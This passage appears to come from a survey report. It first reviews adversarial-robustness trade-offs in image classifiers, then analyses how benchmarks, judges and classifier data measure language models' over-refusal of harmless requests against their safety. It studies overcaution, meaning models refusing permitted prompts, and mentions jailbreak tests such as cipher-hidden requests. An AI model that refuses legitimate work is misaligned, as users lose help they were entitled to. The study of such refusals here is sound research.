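Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap as the classes in that task do. If any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, measured by the largest difference in any single pixel value, then an image changed by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore right on every image and every allowed perturbation.

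They measured the distances in four datasets, setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images:

| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

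Every distance is more than 2ε, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns all the images a distribution could produce, but they measured only the images in the datasets.

That difference matters because a sample from the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, even the closest pair among tens of thousands of cases would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. A classifier that already had the test cases and their labels could be perfectly accurate and robust on them, yet no classifier could be both accurate and robust on new cases. The measured distances therefore rule out overlapping images as a reason for a conflict, but they can't show that photographs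 lack weak, easily altered patterns like those in the constructed task.

Yang and colleagues also examined existing training methods to find the cause of the gap. Their proof relies on the network's output changing slowly as the image changes, and some methods failed to achieve this. Others did this better but generalised poorly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 44% on the test images. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the standard accuracy of a method called TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy for every robust method but slightly lowered robust accuracy for two of them.

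### Why robust learning needs more data

Even if a robust classifier exists, there may be too little data to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a task with two bell-shaped classes. Suppose each of d features averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of about d^(1/4). A simple classifier weights each feature by its average over n training examples, after flipping the sign of examples from the second class. Each weight then has a sampling error of about d^(1/4)/√n.

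On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel out, and a single training example can be enough for 99% accuracy. An attacker can make them add up by shifting each feature in whichever direction does harm. This lowers the classifier's score by about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n, while the score for a typical case is about d. The classifier withstands the attack only if

n > ε²√d, up to a constant.

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data as standard learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better on this task. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which makes √d about 55, but this is only a rough guide to the scale because photographs don't follow two bell curves.

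The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. If every feature has only two possible values, rounding removes small perturbations, so no extra data are needed. MNIST's digits are close to this case because they are nearly black and white, and adversarial training achieved about 90% robust accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 47% robust accuracy and about 87% standard accuracy.

Even when classes are well separated, learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) show this for classifiers with a flat boundary in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. For some distributions where a perfect robust classifier exists, the error under attack shrinks no faster than d/n, where d is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of training examples, while ordinary error shrinks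 as 1/n. The factor d disappears if the classes are further apart than robustness requires.

### What additional images achieved

If scarce data cause part of the conflict, more images should improve both standard and robust accuracy. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used an ordinary classifier to label the new images, then trained a second network on all the images to resist adversarial inputs. Its standard accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for the earlier TRADES model, and its robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4%. True labels would have added little, since *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the gain from the same number of labelled ones.

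*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the extra images need not be real. The researchers trained an image generator on only the original 50,000 images and added its output to the training data. Even extremely blurry images drawn from bell curves fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a better generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) scaled the approach up. All the CIFAR-10 results below use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

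| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only, 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With 100 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With 50 million better generated images, Wang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| With still better images and a larger network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The generators in the second and third rows learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they added no outside information. Much of the earlier shortfall was therefore an optimisation gap. The improvement took a great deal of computation, and accuracy also depends on network size. On a small network, two methods from 2020 and 2023 that *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses for comparison reach only about 81–82% standard and 49–50% robust accuracy.

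### The gap in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary image classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset.

| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
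| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The gap has narrowed but not closed. These three models date from 2024, and the leaderboard had nothing newer in July 2026, though research has continued. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on an image generator's images and also trained them to match its internal features. This improved both standard and robust accuracy on all three datasets. They also note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying an image, because attacks designed for those defences often succeed.

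The measured loss of standard accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. The CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues is 6.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 2.1 points below the figure Bunzel uses for an ordinary network of similar design. That figure comes from a 2016 paper on a related network, so ordinary training can probably do better now. A fairer test would be to train the same network on the same generated images with and without attacks.

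Part of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified under attack. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so confidently. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had produced what looked like a different object.

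Such images also expose a weakness in the argument from separated classes. The nearest CIFAR-10 image of another class may be 0.212 away, yet a change of 0.031 can create a new image that people assign to another class. To count as "robust", a classifier must still give the new image the old label. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The estimate is rough, since all three people belonged to the research team and the images were designed to fool the network, not people.

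The errors on the other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, are real failures, because the raters could still identify those images. Fixing them will probably take better methods, not just more computation. From hundreds of training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about the average they estimated for people on the full set of attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. This forecast is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data.

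Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the failure. They adjusted random noise until a network confidently assigned it to a class, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The images the network labels "cat" thus fill nearly the whole space of images, so some of them lie close to any picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, but even the best had about 250. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the number would make a network robust.

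People's success on the 1,902 images shows that robust accuracy can rise much further, but it doesn't show that standard accuracy can stay at 99.5%. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. A classifier as robust as a person couldn't rely on those patterns, so a few points of the loss in standard accuracy could be unavoidable.

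## Safety and over-refusal: what the test prompts and judges decide

A language model that refuses harmful requests will also refuse some harmless ones, because it can't always tell them apart. The measured size of this trade-off depends on how well the model distinguishes the two, which harmless prompts researchers choose, and what they count as a refusal.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a language model estimates how harmful each request is and refuses when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimates are noisy, so those for harmful and harmless requests overlap. Suppose they form two bell curves with the same spread and centres two standard deviations apart. To catch 95% of harmful requests, the threshold must be 1.64 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful curve. That is 0.36 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, so the model also refuses 36%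 of harmless requests.

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless refused, centres 2 apart | Centres 3 apart | Centres 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

Moving the threshold changes the row, which improves the model on one measure and worsens it on the other, while telling requests apart more accurately changes the column, which can improve both. Some overlap between harmful and harmless requests will remain however good the training is, because two people can send the same words with different intentions. Only further information, such as who is asking, could separate those cases.

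In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues produced an example of each kind of change. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for manipulative political content but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 2% to 74%. If every answer that wasn't unsafe counts as a refusal, the centres for harmful and harmless prompts were about 2.7 standard deviations apart before training and 2.3 after. By this rough estimate, the training mostly lowered the threshold for refusing.

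In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless political prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Raising the refusal threshold until refusals of harmful prompts fell by the same amount would have left the model refusing about 25% of the harmless ones. The distance between the centres of the two groups grew from about 1.8 to 2.9 standard deviations. The evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model, but it shows that much of the original over-refusal was avoidable.

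Finished models can also differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they declined to engage. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% and 6.6%. If Sonnet 5 had a higher threshold for declining and declined only 76.4% of the toxins, it would still decline about 29% of the harmless sequences. Declining is not necessarily the right response to a toxin, since the task was to identify hazards.

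The noise in a model's estimates shows when it accepts one wording of a request and refuses another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) paraphrased each of 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests five times. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But 41% of Mistral's refusals conflicted strongly with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The cutoff for a strong conflict, a score of 0.75, exaggerates this difference, because the average scores were 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen.

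### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Most requests are easy to recognise as harmless, so tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Others use figures of speech, ask for definitions or concern historical events. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts with similar wording, so a model can't do well on both sets by reacting to alarming words alone.

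OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It contains 80,359 automatically generated prompts that look harmful but aren't, in ten categories such as violence, deception and privacy. In one example, a user asks for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and Llama-3-8B refuses. The benchmark also contains 655 harmful prompts.

Prompts designed to provoke over-refusal fall where the distributions of harmless and malicious prompts overlap. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that simple classifiers could separate ordinary prompts from malicious ones but did poorly on these over-refusal prompts. Refusal rates on such prompts are therefore a poor measure of how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

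Suppose a model scores requests for harmfulness, and ordinary requests average four standard deviations below harmful ones, while harmless requests that look harmful average only two below. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, it will also refuse 36% of the harmless requests that look harmful and 0.9% of the ordinary ones. If those that look harmful make up 1% of harmless traffic, the model will refuse about 1.3% of harmless requests overall, but its refusal rate will be 36% on a test made up entirely of harmless prompts that look harmful.

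*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) showed how much the choice of test matters. It reports an audit of 21 open models, although its results table lists 22. The models had about 7 to 72 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma, as well as models developed for particular regions. They gave more than 7.1 million responses to English prompts from four collections: XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has about 125,000 harmless statements about social groups and as many hateful ones, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that six of the models refused.

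| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | ToxiGen | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 32.3% | 1.9% |
| Jais-7B | 3.1% | 4.9% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Airavata-7B, an Indian model, had the highest refusal rate on OR-Bench and ToxiGen but one of the lower rates on XSTest. Teuken-7B, a European model, had the highest rate on XSTest but refused fewer OR-Bench prompts than either Llama model in the table. A researcher's choice of test could therefore change which model looks more overcautious.

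The XSTest refusal rates are probably too low, because the calculation seems to have divided refusals of harmless prompts by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones. Llama-3-8B's rate of 4.22% matches 19 refusals out of 450 but no whole number out of 250, and the other XSTest rates show the same pattern. If this is the error, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the harmless prompts and Teuken-7B refused 20%. Correcting it would multiply every XSTest rate by 1.8, so the models' order wouldn't change.

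An average refusal rate can also hide which harmless prompts a model refuses. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3% of those that referred to Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The audit covered only open models, most of them small, so its rates may not apply to the most capable current systems.

### What counts as a refusal

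Seven million answers were too many for people to read, so Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which each labelled every answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their harmful compliance rates were only weakly correlated (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, for example, the judges' labels gave over-refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful compliance rates of 0.11% and 1.12%.

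Most of the disagreement was over answers that helped indirectly or added a warning or disclaimer. The choice of judge can therefore change how much safer a model seems when it refuses more, even if both judges agree on how many harmless requests it refuses.

A human check did not clearly establish which judge was better. One of the two researchers reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges had given different labels each time, the reviewer could have agreed with only one of them on each answer, so the two counts could not total more than 50. The paper also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest. Either the sample included answers on which the judges agreed, or the labels differed between the two analyses.

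Other studies also find that language models recognise refusals fairly reliably. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), which tested two judges on 1,540 answers, each agreed closely with a human expert, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between two judges on 7,200 answers in six languages. In Telugu, a native speaker's agreement with the main judge was much lower, at 0.56, but 46 of the 68 disagreements came from four prompts.

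High agreement shows that judges apply a rule in the same way, not that the rule is good. The judges in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* had to count an answer as a refusal if it offered a safe alternative, but under the rules of Al Hasan and Biswas, such an answer could count as safe compliance. If someone asks for an extreme diet to lose weight quickly, and the model explains the danger and suggests a safer plan, the model would look unhelpful under the first rule but could look helpful under the second.

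This difference can change the results substantially. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model gives the following answers to 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| Type of answer | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 75 | 10 |
| Partial help or a safe alternative | 15 | 30 |
| Flat refusal | 10 | 60 |

If the middle row counts as refusal, the model refuses 25% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones. If it counts as compliance, those rates fall to 10% and 60%. A developer might teach the model to replace flat refusals with safe alternatives, which is the aim of safe-completion training. Users would get more help, but the scores would not change if the middle row counts as refusal.

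A more detailed classification can record these differences. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) codes whether a model refuses, the reasons it gives and how it phrases the refusal. The researchers compared two judges on 100 human-labelled examples. GPT-5.3 was slightly better at judging whether a model had refused, but GPT-5.5 was better at identifying the reasons, so the better judge depended on what they wanted to measure.

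Judges can also decline to rate an answer. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another rated all of them. If a judge skips a quarter of a model's answers and labels 10% of the rest as refusals, the true refusal rate could be from 7.5% to 32.5%. The skipped answers are unlikely to be a random sample, because judges are more likely to decline when the subject is sensitive.

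### Safety scores that combine several abilities

The threshold model assumes that a language model has one scale of harm. In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested a similar assumption by asking whether scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, measured "harmful refusal", a single tendency to decline dangerous requests. On three of the four relevant datasets, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item.

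Such easy tests can make caution look useless. When a model already passes nearly every item, refusing more can barely raise its safety score, but it can still lower its score on a test of over-refusal.

Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well. Three separate abilities explained its results better than a single tendency to refuse. Refusing direct requests correlated fairly closely with refusing requests within longer scenarios (0.79). Refusing requests for copyrighted text correlated less closely with these two (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised rather than on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

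Copyright did not explain the whole result, because when Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted held-out answers slightly better than one (a prediction loss of 0.278 against 0.293). They conclude that one dimension is too few, but the data don't establish how many there are. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, so their results leave out differences between partly safe answers.

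Combining abilities into one score can also create misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 of HarmBench's 398 usable items. When they matched the models separately on each of the three abilities, the groups differed on only one item. This is consistent with the overall score mixing different strengths, but the more specific matching may also have hidden real differences between the developers.

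Tests of agents often leave out usefulness altogether. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 core benchmarks in May 2026:

| What the benchmark reports | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Only unsafe behaviour | 24 |
| Safety and usefulness separately | 12 |
| One score that combines them | 3 |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 1 |

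The first group, 60% of the total, doesn't show the difference between a careful agent and one that refuses every task. A combined score avoids this problem, but a low one can be hard to interpret. One benchmark counts a web task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a policy, so a low score could mean either that the agent is unsafe or that it can't do the task.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no agreement among the four rankings (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). The benchmarks cover different risks, so they may all be valid. But the choice of benchmark could determine whether a model that refuses more also looks safer.

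Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that a refuse-or-comply score is a poor fit for agents. The score combines whether the agent did the task with whether it resisted misuse, and omits whether the agent stayed within the authority the user gave it. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder could use a tool limited to that folder or one with access to the whole account. Both choices count as compliance, though the second gives the agent more access than the task requires.

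Li and Zhao conclude that the alignment tax is an artifact of combining these questions. A combined score can create an apparent trade-off, but their own evidence suggests that part of the tax is real. They cite models that, after being trained to resist malicious instructions, failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. Scoring usefulness and safety separately would not remove this loss of usefulness.

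### Refusals in live traffic

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but developers rarely publish such records. The best public figures concern Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations with its model Claude and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, covering the same chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, refused about 1.74%. A third version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, a net increase of 19, and increased computation by 23.7%.

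*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of traffic during a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusal rate over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample with rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the classifier flagged, for a different Claude model a year later. Anthropic also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

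Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison of four systems, including their own version of the earlier design:

| System | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of inputs and outputs | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger second check when needed | 0.036% | 27.8 |
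| Final system, which also uses Claude's internal signals | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, not 87%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Even these figures aren't fully comparable, because the systems protected different Claude models. The researchers also set several of the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, so the refusal rates partly reflect that choice.

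The reduction in compute is much larger. In the final system, the first check uses little compute and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. It can flag many harmless conversations because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% in 2025. Those percentages are relative to different Claude models, but the relative compute figures in the table suggest a similar saving. Some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than the two-stage design.

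Some users can face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one chemistry question in 20.

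## What correlations across many models can show

In the largest comparison of finished language models, Deniz and colleagues report a trade-off between safety and usefulness. For each of the 121 models described earlier, they averaged the results from their aiXamine platform into nine scores out of 100, then calculated the correlation, r, between each pair of scores across the models. r runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that models with a high score on one measure tend to have a low score on the other.

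| Pair of scores | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Safety alignment and answering harmless prompts | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Safety alignment and privacy | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

Privacy had little connection with the other scores, apart from safety alignment. Its eight correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six were not statistically significant.

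Deniz and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a safety tax. In their view, as models get better at refusing harmful content, they get worse at answering harmless prompts, so developers must choose between protection and usefulness. But they also attribute the tax to "blunt, refusal-based alignment strategies", which would make it avoidable. By contrast, they think developers can protect privacy by other means, such as removing personal information from training data. The platform tests only finished models, so its results provide no direct evidence about how developers trained them.

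Several names in the results refer to smaller models than a reader might expect. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, both Claude models are from the small Haiku line, "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast. Deniz and colleagues last tested these models in November and December 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations.

### What a correlation of −0.39 can mean

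Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that two scores have in common. For −0.39 this is about 15%, so most of the variation in how models treat harmless prompts is unrelated to their resistance to jailbreaks. For safety alignment, the share is about 5%.

Even a perfect correlation would describe only the models that developers chose to build. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, 14 are worse than some other model on one of the two measures and no better on the other. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 94.4 for answering harmless prompts, but GPT-4o scored 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3. Among the other six models, those that resist jailbreaks better score lower for answering harmless prompts, from Gemini 3 Flash to Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks and 79.6 for answering harmless prompts. But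 this pattern always appears after removing the models that do worse than another on one measure and no better on the other, as in the earlier example of one model trained five times.

Differences between developers can produce a negative correlation even if every developer improves on both measures. In this invented example, two developers each release three models:

| Developer | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless prompts answered |
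|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80, 85, 90 | 70, 75, 80 |
| Permissive | 50, 55, 60 | 85, 90, 95 |

Each developer's models get safer and more helpful together, yet the correlation across all six is −0.72.

General capability can have the opposite effect and hide a conflict. Suppose a model's jailbreak score is its capability plus its caution, and its score on harmless prompts is its capability minus its caution. If capability and caution vary independently, with variances V₁ and V₂, then

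r = (V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂).

If capability and caution have equal variances, the correlation between safety and helpfulness is zero, even though at any given level of capability each point of safety gained is a point of helpfulness lost. A correlation of −0.39 would arise if the variance of caution were about 2.3 times that of capability. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with either a strict trade-off or no trade-off.

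Capability can also lower a safety score. One of the jailbreak tests hides harmful requests in ciphers, and a model that can't read a cipher can't comply with the request. This may partly explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 67.6 for jailbreak resistance and the far larger Llama-3.3-70B scored only 47.8.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. It is −0.39 across all 121 models but −0.66 among the top 20. Selecting models by an overall score that includes both measures can strengthen the negative correlation, because a model that does badly on both is unlikely to reach the top 20, while a model that does badly on only one still can. Five of the 20 are Qwen3.5 models with nearly identical scores, and keeping only one of them changes the correlation to −0.60. Similarities between models also make the published confidence intervals too narrow. If the 121 models carried only as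 much information as 30 unrelated ones, the interval around −0.39 would run from about −0.66 to −0.03.

Very easy tests weaken correlations because models' scores on them vary little. All 20 leading models scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, one of the nine parts of the safety alignment score.

The last difficulty is that refusals affect several of the scores. A program that refused a random 30% of all requests would refuse 30% of the harmful ones and answer 70% of the harmless ones. Across such programs with different refusal rates, the correlation between the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered would be −1, even though none of the programs distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the privacy tests also rewards models for declining requests for personal details, which may help explain why privacy correlates with safety alignment.

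### Successive models from the same developer

Comparing a model with its successor removes lasting differences between developers. These are six such comparisons from the aiXamine results:

| Older and newer model | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku | 70.5 to 98.5 | 67.2 to 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash | 49.7 to 70.3 | 90.4 to 94.4 |
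| GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini | 51.4 to 90.2 | 94.4 to 87.9 |
| Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | 47.4 to 73.2 | 94.4 to 88.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B | 67.0 to 48.0 | 73.8 to 94.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 48.0 to 73.6 | 94.6 to 85.3 |

In four of the six pairs, one score rose and the other fell, which suggests that developers often trade one for the other. But the sizes of the changes vary widely, and the first two pairs improved on both measures. The Gemma models also improved on both over two generations, from 67.0 and 73.8 to 73.6 and 85.3. These cases refute the claim that a safer model must answer fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor. They don't rule out a trade-off, because the newer models were also more capable in other ways and might have answered even more harmless prompts with less safety training.

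The 15-point gain in Claude Haiku's average score between the two versions also comes entirely from one test, OR-Bench, where the share of prompts answered rose from 20% to 81%. Scores rose on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, but fell from 91% to 81% on XSTest and from 84% to 76% on WildGuard. Without OR-Bench, both versions average 82.9.

### The same comparison with new prompts

Models may have seen public test prompts in training, so *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses newly generated ones. It bases harmful prompts on documented incidents involving AI and harmless ones on Wikipedia articles, and favours prompts on which models disagreed. Two people checked 200 prompts of each kind, and both agreed with the original label on 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 99% of the harmless ones.

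Across the tested models, the rank correlation between safety and refusing harmless prompts was 0.836, much stronger than any correlation in aiXamine. A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their scores. The paper's scores match the published figure only without four Gemma 3 models. With all 24 models, the correlation is about 0.77. An appendix also lists very different safety rates for some models, apparently from the same judge and prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another. The second table still gives a rank correlation of about 0.78 for the 19 models with both scores.

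Deniz and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones lie on a single axis, and that current training can't separate the two. The threshold model described earlier can be used to check this, because it converts a language model's two scores into the distance, in standard deviations, between its estimates of harm for harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Safe on harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts | Implied distance |
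|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% | 3.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.2% | 96.8% | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% | 3.7 |

If models differed along only one axis, they would all have the same distance. The distances are rough, since a safe answer isn't always a refusal, but they suggest that models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how readily they refuse. The two versions of Claude Haiku differ in both ways. If the older version had only relaxed its threshold until it was as safe as the newer one, it would have answered about 92% of the harmless prompts. So most of the rise from 68% to 97% could come from a more permissive threshold, and the last few points from telling the two kinds of request apart better.

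The new over-refusal prompts rank models in much the same order as the older tests combined. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.649. Against individual older tests, τ was 0.596 for OR-Bench, 0.444 for WildGuard and 0.377 for OKTest, but −0.163 for XSTest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is possibly because aiXamine uses all 450 XSTest prompts, including the 200 harmful ones, so its score may partly reward refusal. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 92% on XSTest but answered only 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

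The older safety score agreed much less with the new one (τ = −0.016). The older score averages nine tests, seven of which check whether a model refuses harmful prompts and two of which use moderation software to look for harmful content in its output. The seven refusal tests alone gave a τ of 0.670, so averaging different kinds of test can hide a relationship. This may partly explain why safety alignment had the weaker of the two negative correlations in aiXamine.

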